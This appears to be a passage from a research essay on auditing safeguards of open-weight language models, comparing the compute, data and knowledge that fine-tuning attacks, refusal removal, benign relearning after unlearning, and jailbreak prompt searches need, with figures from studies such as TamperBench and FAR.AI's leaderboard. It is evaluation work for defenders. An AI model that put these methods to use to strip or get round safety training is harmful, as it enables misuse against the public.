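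Feng and colleagues limit their attacker's compute by assuming that nobody would take a pretrained model and teach it to follow instructions without any safety training. They estimate that this would take 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours, or $1,500 to $7,700 at $3 an hour. That is far more than their own attacks cost, but a small company or a determined individual could pay it. If the developer has also released the pretrained model, an attacker who has the instruction data could train that instead of removing the refusals, so refusal training can hardly add more than this amount to the attacker's costs.

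### Four ways to anticipate an attack

*A Few Steps Further* (May 2026) explains why a defence that survives a short attack may fail in a longer one. It surveys fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning. Twelve mainly try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and three let it learn but try to make it lose its general ability in the process. The paper reduces their training objectives to four templates, each adding something to an ordinary loss L_align that keeps the model safe and useful. Below, θ stands for the released weights.

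Six of the defences protect a neighbourhood around θ. They minimise the worst loss over a set Δ of small changes:

max L_align(θ + δ) over all δ in Δ

If a defence disturbs the model during training with changes from a set Δ, the model should keep refusing as long as the attacker's total change stays inside Δ. Each training step the attacker takes can add to that change, and nothing keeps it inside Δ after release. These defences differ mainly in what they disturb, such as the weights or the activations.

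The RepNoise method instead removes information by adding a penalty that pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise, so fine-tuning has little information to start from. But the attacker also has the weights that produce the noise, and further training can make the activations informative again.

Five defences simulate the attack in advance. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data to get weights θ′ and adds a penalty R(θ′) if the copy has become harmful or, in one defence, if it is still useful. Some simulate only one step, while TAR simulates a longer run and checks several points along it. The penalty covers only the simulated points, so a simulation that stopped at step 64, for example, gives no assurance about step 1,000 of an attack.

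Another defence, KT-IPA, combines the removal of information with simulated attacks. The remaining two, SEAM and SDD, tie harmful learning to a loss of ability. SEAM does this with gradients. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_c the gradient of the loss L_c on harmless tasks. After one attack step with learning rate η, the loss on harmless tasks is approximately

L_c(θ − η·g_h) ≈ L_c(θ) − η·(g_h · g_c)

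SEAM trains the model so that the gradients of its losses on harmful and harmless data point in opposite directions. An attacker's step that lowers the harmful loss therefore raises the harmless loss. This is an approximation that holds only close to the starting weights θ. Both gradients change as the weights move, and later steps may make the model more harmful without damaging it further.

These arguments show that the developer's training objective doesn't cover a long attack, but not that such an attack will succeed. A defence might hold against attacks much longer than those it was built to resist.

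### Seventy-two longer attacks

*A Few Steps Further* applied six of the fifteen defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Three protect a neighbourhood (Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning), two simulate an attack (Booster and CTRAP), and one ties harmful learning to a loss of ability (SDD). It attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and attacked the four undefended models in the same way for comparison.

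Every run used LoRA on the same 9,000 pairs of harmful requests and answers, for three passes in batches of 8. The researchers saved 21 checkpoints per run, each at roughly 1.5 times as many steps as the last. At each checkpoint, they measured harmfulness as the average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 other requests, and general ability as the average accuracy on four tests totaling 600 questions. Plotting both against the amount of training shows how they change as the attacker trains longer.

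Harmfulness was higher at the end of all 72 runs than at release. The mean rise was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in most runs harmfulness began to rise within the first pass. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, almost level with the undefended model's 0.528. On Llama-2 at the same learning rate, the harmfulness of the model protected by Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and its general ability also rose, from 0.451 to 0.537.

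The count of 72 includes any rise in harmfulness, the smallest being 0.022, so it is not a count of successful attacks. The attack failed most clearly against VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. VAA had also lowered Zephyr's general ability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack began. On Qwen3 with VAA, at the highest learning rate, harmfulness reached 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. Guessing would score about the same, so the attacker would have had little use for the resulting model. CTRAP on Zephyr is a less clear case, since harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. Whether this attack succeeded depends on how much loss of ability the success condition allows.

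The study has some limits as a test of compute. The researchers ran each setting only once. They used one dataset, so after the first pass the attacker was training on examples it had already used, and new ones might have made the attack more effective. They had to adapt some defences, including SAM-unlearning, which its developers designed to remove biology knowledge, not to preserve refusals. They tested no defence that works by removing information.

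The cost curves probably overstate how much training a short attack needs. Each run began with a 337-step warm-up, during which the learning rate rose from zero to its peak. If the rise was linear, the first 104 steps moved the weights about as far as 16 steps at the peak rate could have. An attacker who planned to stop at 104 steps would have used a shorter warm-up. An auditor can save money by using one long run to assess many budgets, but should add a few separate short runs with training settings chosen for their length.

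These attacks were long for the field but used little compute. The software cut each example off at 512 tokens, so a run processed at most 13.8 million tokens, less than a twentieth of the text in the Deep Ignorance attack. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this takes at most 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP. At the efficiency of the Deep Ignorance run, that is less than two GPU-hours, or about $5.

### The doubling check

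Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers faced the same problem earlier. *A Few Steps Further* reports that Carlini and colleagues (2019) advised evaluators to plot an attack's success against the number of iterations and to confirm that doubling the iterations does not increase it. They saw few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. For fine-tuning, the auditor compares the result after k steps with the result after 2k. If the second is clearly higher, the attack was still making progress after k steps.

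The results that Yan and colleagues report for the Harry Potter novels fail this check. On one of their measures, how well the model answers questions about the forgotten text, the original model scored 45.9. After unlearning with PRISM, the model scored 0.3 following a 50-step attack, 16.8 following 75 steps and 33.0 following 100, which is more than two thirds of the original score. An auditor who stopped at 50 steps would have wrongly concluded that the unlearning had held. PRISM still did better than most of the other methods at keeping the model from reproducing passages word for word.

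The check shows whether the auditor trained for long enough. An audit can pass it even when the safeguard failed, because the attack curve also levels off once the safeguard has been completely removed. The height at which the curve levels off shows how well the safeguard held.

Probably no safeguard could keep the curve low forever. Evaluators of image classifiers usually let the attacker make only small changes to each picture, so a long enough search finds the best change allowed, and more iterations add nothing. Fine-tuning has no such limit, because the set of models the attacker can reach grows as training continues. With enough text, the attacker could eventually repeat all of pretraining, which would cost about $47,000 for a Deep Ignorance model at the assumed price.

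A safeguard can hold up against longer training, however, if the attacker's data stays fixed. The filtered Deep Ignorance models learned nothing about biological threats from Wikipedia text, and there is no reason to think that another ten passes would have changed this. TokenBuncher, Feng and colleagues' defence against reinforcement learning, also held up. It trains the model to answer harmful requests in nearly the same way every time, which leaves the attacker's scoring program with almost no differences to reward. After 200 steps, a classifier judged 1.25% of the model's answers harmful on one set of harmful requests and 1.92% on another, and both figures were the same after 500 steps.

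That result applies to one type of attack with one type of data. When Feng and colleagues trained on requests disguised as role-play and invented scenarios, the two figures rose to 13.5% and 14.1%. The figures fell after they added some of these requests to the defence's training. They also concede that an attacker who starts with ordinary fine-tuning can bring back some harmful answers, though the model loses much of its general ability. An auditor who reports a flat curve should therefore say which training method and data produced it.

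### Raising the cost

A developer might reply that the doubling check is too strict. Unlimited computing would also break most encryption, and a safeguard could be worthwhile if it made attacks too expensive for most people. Feng and colleagues set a goal of this sort, counting a defence as successful if it makes the attack too slow for a realistic budget or leaves the attacked model too poor to be useful.

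The reply is reasonable, but whether it helps a particular safeguard depends on the price of the attack, not the number of steps. A step of the Deep Ignorance attack cost about one cent. If a safeguard raised the training needed from 100 such steps to 10,000, the price would rise from $1 to $100. That would deter people who are merely curious, but hardly anyone with a serious purpose. An increase from $10,000 to $1 million would exclude far more attackers, although it is also a hundredfold increase.

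Larger models cost more to attack. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, training on the same 305 million tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP and cost about $1,500 at the same efficiency. That price covers one run with settings that work, and an attacker may need several runs to find them. But if one attacker posts the altered weights, others can use them without paying for the training. The price of compute therefore protects best against attackers who work alone and don't share the result.

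Developers who rely on this argument need to estimate what the attack costs, which they can't do from a test that ended before the attack worked. If harmfulness is still rising when the auditor's budget runs out, the report should include the gain from the last doubling of training. Suppose that harmfulness rose from 0.10 to 0.18 between 5,000 and 10,000 steps, and that the attack counts as successful at 0.30. The auditor could accurately report that the model "resisted 10,000 steps", but the developer would also want to know that another $100 of training might be enough to reach 0.30.

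## Attempts: samples, prompts and training runs

An attacker who fails can try again, so a safeguard that blocks one attempt may still fail within a thousand. Researchers use the words "queries", "trials" and "attempts" for three different activities. An attacker can send the same prompt repeatedly and get different answers, because language models generate text partly at random. The attacker can also try many different prompts, or train many altered versions of the model and keep the best one.

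An audit has to state which of samples, prompts and training runs it counts as attempts. Suppose an attacker trains 40 versions of a model, tries 10 prompts on each and samples 100 answers to each prompt. That makes 40 training runs, 400 prompt tests and 40,000 answers. These attempts also take very different amounts of compute. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a 300-token answer from an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4.8 × 10^12 FLOP. The 10,000-step attack in Deep Ignorance used as much compute as 2.7 million such answers.

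### Query limits on hosted and downloaded models

An attacker can't get past the query limit on a hosted model by adding hardware. Cryptographers count an adversary's queries separately from its running time for a similar reason, since only the key holder can answer them.

An attacker can save queries to a hosted model by searching for a prompt on an open-weight model and sending only the finished prompt to the hosted one. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, tested this with a 0.5-billion-parameter model for the search and a different 8-billion-parameter model in place of a hosted target. The transferred prompts succeeded on 15% of harmful requests. Success rose quickly at first, then levelled off, so more searching on the small model would probably have helped little.

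Nobody counts the queries an attacker sends to a downloaded copy of a model, so the only limit is how much text the attacker's chips can generate. At the efficiency of the Deep Ignorance training run and $3 per GPU-hour, 1,000 answers of 300 tokens would cost about 4 cents. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train on it, but even a tenfold loss would raise the cost to only 40 cents. An auditor who stops at 100 queries when testing a released model therefore needs another reason for the limit, such as the time a person needs to read the answers.

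### Asking the same question again

Let p be the probability that one answer contains what the safeguard should suppress. A single answer is then clean with probability 1 − p. If the answers are independent, k of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For a leak rate of 0.2%, this gives 2% after 10 samples, 18% after 100 and 86% after 1,000.

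Unlearning audits that read one answer per question will usually miss such a leak. With one sampled answer to each of 100 questions, the auditor would see no leak 82% of the time. Some tests remove the randomness by making the model choose the most likely token at every step, so a rare leak never appears, however often the auditor repeats the question. The original test code for RepNoise did this, as Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

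A few repeats are not enough to catch rare compliance either. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of hosted models by the research organisation FAR.AI, sent each harmful request ten times without any attack, to simulate someone who keeps asking until the model complies. Ten samples are enough to detect a model that complies a quarter of the time, but an auditor needs about 1,500 for a 95% chance of catching one that complies 0.2% of the time.

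Auditors also need many samples per question, because an average leak rate can hide large differences between questions. If a model leaks 0.2% of the time on every one of 100 questions, an attacker who draws 1,000 samples per question would get answers to about 86 of them. Another model might leak 2% of the time on ten questions and never on the other 90. Its average is also 0.2%, but the attacker would get answers to at most ten questions.

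A correct answer is of little use to an attacker who can't recognise it. An attacker can easily tell compliance from refusal, so repeated sampling is a serious threat to refusal training. After unlearning, the attacker might have one correct answer among 999 wrong ones and lack the knowledge to pick it out. The auditor, who has an answer key, could then overstate the danger. Multiple-choice tests are an extreme case, since someone guessing at random among four options will pick the right one at least once in ten tries 94% of the time. An audit of unlearning should therefore use open questions and report both how often any of the k answers is correct and how often the attacker could identify the correct one, for example by taking the most frequent answer.

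### Measuring prompt attacks in FLOP

A limit on the number of prompts does not account for the computation needed to produce each one. An attacker may take a prompt from a list of templates, have a second language model rewrite it after each refusal, or use the target model's gradients to search for effective text. In the gradient method that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested, the attacker evaluates 128 candidates on the target model to produce each new prompt.

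They convert all these quantities into FLOP. The total for one step of an attack includes the compute used by the target model, any model that rewrites prompts, and the model that judges whether the answer is harmful. They then plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average compute used per request. The main summary number is the compute at which an attack first succeeds on half the requests.

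The table gives this figure in TFLOP (10^12 FLOP) for 200 harmful requests, with at most ten queries each. The percentages are success rates after ten queries. Tulu 3 is a family of models whose developers published a version from each stage of training.

| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting by a second model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, pretrained only | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
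| + fine-tuning on example answers | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| + training on preferences | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| + reinforcement learning | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

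All three attacks succeeded on every request against the pretrained Tulu model, so a success rate alone would not distinguish them. Gradient search required more than six times as much compute as templates. The later training stages made Tulu easier to attack than it had been after fine-tuning on example answers. For Qwen3, extra safety training increased the compute required by the two less demanding attacks but made gradient search much more effective. An auditor who tested only one type of attack could have reached the wrong conclusion about that training. On the safety-trained model, the compute required by templates varied about fivefold between categories of harm.

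Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models take much more compute to attack by gradient search but only slightly more to attack with templates. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, compute rose 20-fold for gradient search and 2.8-fold for templates. The 2.8-fold figure probably reflects the judge more than the target. A 250-token answer from the smallest model takes only about 0.25 TFLOP, so nearly all of the template attack's 8 TFLOP must come from the 8-billion-parameter judge. If the attacker read the answers instead of using a judge, one answer from the larger model would take 14 times as much compute as one from the smaller.

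"Not reached" means not reached within ten queries. The rewriting attack on the fine-tuned Tulu model had succeeded on 42% of requests after ten queries, and a few more might have taken it past 50%. The FLOP figures understate the chip time. Gradient search on the 200 requests took 3 to 10 GPU-hours, or up to three minutes per request, while 521 TFLOP would take about five seconds at the efficiency of the Deep Ignorance run. Three minutes still costs only 15 cents at $3 per GPU-hour.

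An auditor of an open-weight model also has to compare these attacks with fine-tuning. Most prompt searches have to start again for each request, whereas an attacker can fine-tune the model once and then ask it anything. The single-step fine-tuning run in the comparison of 65 unlearned models took about 1,600 TFLOP, roughly three times what gradient search used per request on the later Tulu models.

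### The price of a reusable prompt

Some prompt techniques work for many requests, and FAR.AI's measure estimates the dollar cost of finding one. Timm and colleagues tested the flagship models that four companies offered in July 2026, all of them hosted. They made 1,000 candidate techniques by combining known building blocks at random, and an experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand. They called a candidate universal in a domain, such as chemistry or cybersecurity, if it worked on at least 75% of that domain's 72 harmful requests.

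The measure assumes that an attacker draws candidates at random and tries each on 8 requests. Candidates that work on fewer than half are discarded, and the attacker tests the others on up to 103 samples before relying on them. The expected cost is

price per query × queries per candidate × candidates per success × correction for near-duplicates

The last factor increases the budget an attacker needs if the successful candidates are mostly variations on one idea, because ten such variations provide fewer separate ways to defeat the mitigation than ten different ideas would.

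In the four domains other than biology, a universal technique cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skipped the quick first test and ran the full test on every candidate would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and about $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues found no universal technique for either model in biology, and none in any domain for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They give the price in these cases as "more than $14,200".

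This lower bound comes from the statistical rule of three. If a fraction r of all candidates would work, the probability that n random ones all fail is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After 1,000 failures, there is therefore 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of such candidates work. A random search would then need at least 333 candidates per success on average, and multiplying that number by the cost of testing a candidate gives a minimum price. The published bound is the same for all four models, and for attackers with and without the quick test, although their costs per candidate must differ. It seems safer to read it as a shared lower bound than as a price for each model.

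The bound also applies only to attackers who draw at random from the same pool of techniques. Someone with a better method might need far fewer attempts. For Grok, 385 of the tester's 500 hand-made candidates were universal (77%), compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones (6%). For Gemini, the figures were 231 (46%) and 18 (2%). Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adjust a prompt in response to the target's answers, which they consider particularly effective against the best-defended models.

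The measure also doesn't carry over directly to a released model. Its prices are for queries that pass through a company's interface and any filters the company has installed, and the formula has no term for banned accounts. But the same basic formula is useful for any type of attempt. The expected cost of success is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of succeeding. If a $100 training run succeeds one time in five, an attacker should expect to spend $500.

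### Repeating a training run

The history of two safeguards shows how misleading a single training run can be. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. They tested it with 28 attacks, most of which ran for 1,000 training steps and some for 5,000. On average, these attacks raised the model's score on hazardous biology questions from 24.0% to only 31.3%, compared with an average of 57.7% after attacks on a model protected by RMU, an ordinary unlearning method. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that TAR could withstand attacks of up to 5,000 steps on new data.

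The 28 adversaries were variations on fine-tuning, and Qi and colleagues note that 20 of them used the same dataset. Only two used LoRA or a similar method, and both succeeded. Tamirisa and colleagues reported this failure themselves, but averaging made it look minor. If 26 attacks leave a score at 25% and two raise it to 65%, the average is below 28%, but a real attacker would use one of the two that work.

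RepNoise's developers had reported that models protected with it kept refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated some of the original attacks on RepNoise and TAR with small changes, running each attack five times.

| Change | Result for TAR | Result for RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| New random seeds | The best run scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio in each of three attacks. The original tests had found no recovery in two of them and about 45% in the third. | At two of three learning rates, the best run was almost as harmful as the undefended model after the same attack. |
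| Standard training software | Attacks became more stable and generally more successful. | The model was as vulnerable as the undefended one. |
| Different learning-rate schedule | Attacks consistently recovered most of the original score. | – |
| Harmless training data | Harmless biology text recovered most of the original score. | 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour. |

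The random seed determines, among other things, the order in which the model sees the training examples. The published results for both safeguards lay within the range of the five new runs, so the original researchers had accurately reported one outcome of a process that varies a lot. The formula for repeated sampling also applies to training runs. If a run succeeds 40% of the time, an auditor will miss the weakness 60% of the time with one run, but only 8% of the time with five.

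The results with harmless data suggest that TAR, like circuit breaking, had left much of the hazardous knowledge in place. Even without further training, an earlier version of TAR scored about 25% in the usual test format but over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers. Each question format therefore also counts as an attempt, and an auditor should try several before concluding that the knowledge is gone.

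### Searching for the best training run

An attacker who doesn't know which settings work can search for them. For each pair of a model and a fine-tuning attack, *TamperBench* runs 40 trials with different learning rates, numbers of steps and other settings. It keeps the most harmful model whose loss of general ability stays within a limit. The study covers 21 open-weight models, including five with published defences, and nine attacks. The search applies to only eight of the attacks, because the ninth, which manipulates the model's internal representation of a prompt, took too much computation to repeat. The search takes 6,720 training runs in total.

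The most successful attack raised every model's StrongREJECT score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model without it, but it had reduced the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Shorter searches of 30 trials on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, reached scores of 0.86 and 0.93 by fine-tuning on only 64 harmful examples.

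A developer could object that this comparison favours the attacker, who gets 40 tries while the defence has fixed settings. *TamperBench* also tuned the settings of two defences, using an attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. One of them, Booster, then held the score on an 8-billion-parameter model to 0.07 against this weak attack, compared with 0.56 for the undefended model. Tuning made little difference against the full-strength attack, where every tuned defence still ended at 0.82 or above.

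If an audit uses a search, its budget has to include the whole search. If one Deep Ignorance run takes 34 GPU-hours and costs about $100, a search of 40 runs takes 1,360 GPU-hours and costs about $4,100. That search uses 8.7% as much chip time as pretraining the model. As with smartcards, the auditor should report the cost of finding the attack (the whole search) separately from the cost of repeating it (one run).

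Attackers can reduce the compute a search needs by stopping poor runs early, much as FAR.AI's hypothetical attacker discards weak prompts after eight requests. If an attacker starts all 40 runs, stops each after a tenth of its length and finishes only the four most promising, the search takes 258 GPU-hours instead of 1,360. This works only if early progress predicts the final result, so it could fail against a defence that only delays recovery.

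Choosing the best of many runs also makes the attack look more successful than it was. On a test of 868 questions, a model with a true score of 35% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If 40 runs were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the best would appear about 3.5 points better than it was. The real effect is smaller when all runs are tested on the same questions, because their errors are partly shared. An auditor can remove this bias by retesting the chosen model on questions that were not used to choose it.

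### What forty failures show

If an attack succeeds with probability q per run, 40 independent runs all fail with probability (1 − q)^40. This equals 5% when q is 7.2%. An auditor who sees no success in 40 runs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the attack's success rate is below about 7%.

That is a weaker result than it may sound. An attack with a 7% success rate would work about half the time for someone who could afford ten runs. Stronger claims quickly become expensive:

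| Independent runs, all failed | Success rate below (95% confidence) | GPU-hours at 34 per run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 170 |
| 40 | 7.2% | 1,360 |
| 299 | 1% | 10,166 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 101,830 |

The last row would take more than six times as much chip time as pretraining the model did. Auditors can do more runs for the same money by testing shorter attacks, but the result would then apply only to attacks of that length.

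The calculation also assumes that every run is an independent draw from the same distribution. Forty runs that differ only in their random seed provide evidence about new seeds with the same settings, but not about a different learning-rate schedule. If the auditor draws the settings at random from a wide range, the bound applies to an attacker who does the same, though most attackers would choose their settings more sensibly.

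A tuned search breaks the assumption of independence. *TamperBench* describes its 40 trials as independent, but its search software uses the results of earlier trials to choose the settings for later ones. The 7% bound doesn't apply because the chance of success changes between trials. It may rise as the software finds better settings, or stay low if the search gets stuck among poor ones. An auditor could treat the whole search as one attempt and repeat it from different starting points. If five searches all failed, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that such a search succeeds less than 45% of the time. At 34 GPU-hours per trial, the five searches would take 6,800 GPU-hours.

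Adaptive attackers are a more fundamental problem, because they study the defence and design an attack for it. When Qi and colleagues examined failed attacks on TAR, they found extremely large gradients in the first few steps, which probably changed the weights so much that the model stopped working. The defence seemed to depend on this instability. When they used a learning-rate schedule that kept the early steps small, the attack worked reliably. An auditor could not have predicted this from the success rate of the old settings, because the new attack was not a random draw from the attacks already tested.

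Defences against prompt-based attacks have also proved weaker than first reported. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose adaptive attacks broke 12 recent defences with success rates above 90%, although the original tests had reported rates near zero. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks themselves and expect that such attacks would lower their robustness estimates.

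No auditor can try every adaptive attack, so Qi and colleagues suggest making narrower claims. They give the example of burglar-resistant safes, where a TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly claim only that a safeguard survives ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, which would still protect users who might otherwise remove it by accident. But if the claim covers deliberate attackers, Qi and colleagues want the tests to include attacks designed for that defence.

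After a failed attack, the auditor should report the number of runs, how the team chose each one, how long it studied the defence and what it changed after each failure, even though no formula turns a month of study into a confidence level.

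## Data, skill and knowledge of the defence

Computing time is the easiest part of an attacker's budget to price, and often the smallest. Filtering withstood the long attack on the Deep Ignorance models better than other safeguards did, and one run of that attack cost only about $100 in chip time. That figure leaves out the attackers' 24,453 well-chosen scientific papers, their experience with fine-tuning and their complete knowledge of the safeguard.

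### What training data costs

O'Brien and colleagues think that data may be the main obstacle for an attacker, since extra training steps cost so little. They cite Li and colleagues, who spent more than $200,000 on WMDP's datasets and evaluations. From this they infer that an attacker might need a lot of expert help and tens of thousands of dollars to get the data, hundreds of times the price of the training run. They also suspect that text about truly dangerous work would be even harder to assemble.

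The $200,000 is a poor estimate of an attacker's costs, though, because it includes the cost of exam questions that experts wrote, and an attacker needs only documents. Li and colleagues also share their document collection with researchers who register, so other teams don't have to pay to compile one. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that harmless-looking answers from a stronger hosted model can also serve as training data.

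The Deep Ignorance attack used text that matched the gap in the models' knowledge unusually well. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model compile the filter's list of suspicious terms from the same 24,453 papers that they later used for the attack. A real attacker's text would probably match less closely. But the attack always used the whole collection, so the results don't show whether 1,000 papers would have done nearly as well. An auditor could test this by repeating the attack with 1%, 10% and 100% of the documents.

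A rise in test scores can also be misleading. In a side experiment, O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the papers to contain false biology and trained filtered models on them, hoping to make the models more ignorant. Scores on the biology questions often went up. The team suspects that training on text that resembled real biology helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test. An auditor who attacks a model by training it on real papers could therefore run a control with falsified ones. If both raise the score equally, the attack has probably taught the model little biology.

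How much data an attacker needs depends mostly on the safeguard. Refusal ablation needs no curated training data, whereas an attacker trying to undo data filtering has to supply data on the subject that was filtered out. The amount needed to undo unlearning is less clear.

### Benign relearning

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating*, showed that an attack on unlearning may need little data. In one experiment, they trained a model on the Harry Potter novels and related text, then applied unlearning. They then fine-tuned the model on part of the same text, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". When unlearning had been light, the model produced the missing name in more than 70% of tests. Heavier unlearning made the name harder to recover.

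Another experiment tested whether public information could restore unlearned knowledge. For 15 WMDP questions, the researchers collected general background text and removed anything that answered a test question. They then fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on this text and asked 70 questions without the multiple-choice options. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The original model scored 5.92. Three unlearning methods, applied with LoRA, lowered the score to between 1.0 and 1.67, and relearning raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2. Relearning therefore reversed most of the apparent loss, although the grades measure how relevant an answer is, so a fluent but wrong answer could still score well.

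A smaller experiment suggests why this "benign relearning" works. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" kept recurring, then used unlearning until it never produced the pair. When they retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark", the model began to add "Mark" again. Unlearning had made each name less likely without breaking the link between them. Relearning also depended on the strength of that link. When the pair had appeared seven times in each list, the model produced it in every test after 17 steps of relearning, but when it had appeared only once, the model never did.

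*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, found that training on text closer to the forgotten subject restores more of the forgotten knowledge. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. The closely related datasets in *BLUR* were larger, so one pass over them took more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and used the best result during training, most of the difference disappeared. On the Harry Potter benchmark, meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

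Their explanation is that the form of the sentences matters more than the topic. They used unlearning to make a model forget the names of some invented authors. Questions about the same authors' birthplaces or occupations did little to bring the names back, even though at least some of those questions contained the name. Questions that asked for other authors' names in the same wording restored them quickly. To measure the resemblance between two sentences, they count the single-character edits d that turn one into the other and divide by the length of the longer:

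similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence)

"Cat" and "cart" differ by one edit, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The questions with the same wording had an average similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten ones, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

Other results fit this account less well. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a few samples related to the forgotten material fully restored it, while unrelated samples failed. Yet training on WMDP's biology or cybersecurity material also restored knowledge of the other subject. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) assumes the attacker doesn't have the exact data the developer used for unlearning. It reports that an attack on its own method recovered little beyond the facts the attacker supplied, whereas a rival method's score on the forgotten material rose to 58%. No single type of text is reliably the most effective,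 so an auditor should try several, with the same number of training steps for each.

### Putting the documents in the prompt

An attacker who has the right documents may not need to train a model on them. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers and had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who could read the abstract. The model being tested saw only the question in the "closed-book" version of the test, and also saw the abstract in the "open-book" version.

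The filtered models did well on the open-book test. With circuit breaking added, they failed it even when given the answer, so the two safeguards complement each other. But no safeguard or combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out in a footnote that a person who can search for such documents could also read them without the model, which would then add little. This is a fair objection to treating the open-book score as a measure of danger, especially since they designed the questions to be easy for anyone with the abstract. The objection is weaker for work that requires combining hundreds of technical papers, which the test didn't cover. An auditor who allows documents in the prompt should compare the model's help with what a person achieves using the same documents and an ordinary search engine.

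### Stating the data budget

The auditor should describe the attacker's data in more detail than "the attacker had 5,000 documents". The auditor should state where the text came from, who could get it and at what price, and give the number of different documents and their total length, not counting repeated passes. The auditor also has to describe how close the text is to the removed material, since this affects how to interpret a successful attack.

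| Attacker's text | What a successful attack suggests |
|---|---|
| Unrelated text or filler | The knowledge was still in the weights |
| Same wording, different subject | The knowledge was still in the weights |
| Same subject, without the test answers | Much of the knowledge was probably still there, but the model may have worked out some answers from the new text |
| Part of the removed material | The knowledge was probably still there, if the model also recovers the part the attacker lacked |
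| All of the removed material | The attacker may have taught the subject again |

The attacker ends up with a dangerous model in every case, but the developer's response would depend on what data the attack needed. If filler text is enough, the unlearning has failed. If the attack works only with all of the removed material, the remaining protection depends on how hard that material is to obtain.

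### What the attacker knows about the safeguard

An attacker might know which method the developer used, have its code and settings, or have the data used to apply it, such as the documents used for unlearning. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an auditor would assume that the attacker knows the method and has the code.

The value of a secret setting is sometimes easy to estimate. The unlearning method RMU corrupts the activations at a layer the developer chooses. Hu and colleagues could attack it without knowing the layer, but their attack worked much better when they knew it. Zephyr-7B has 32 layers, so an attacker could try them all. Keeping the layer secret therefore multiplies the cost of the attack by at most 32 (five bits of security), which adds no more than $155 if one run costs $5.

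Secrecy matters more when a safeguard works by deception. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained models to give fluent but wrong answers to hazardous requests after someone removes their refusals. Seven of the eight models met the criteria he had set in advance. After an attack, 51% to 90% of their answers contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail, and nothing marked which answers were wrong.

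An attacker who suspects that answers may be false can sample many of them, combine the details that recur most often and discard unclear cases, whereas an unsuspecting attacker may trust the first answer. With 64 samples per request, the suspicious attacker accepted combined answers to 13 of 24 requests on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, and all 13 were correct. On Qwen3-14B, the same attacker accepted answers to 15 of 74 requests, and ten of those answers contained a false critical detail. An audit that assumed an unsuspecting attacker would not have shown how much better the defence works on Qwen3-14B.

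Russinovich also says that his claim doesn't cover attackers who have another source of correct information, and a public copy of the original model would make the defence useless.

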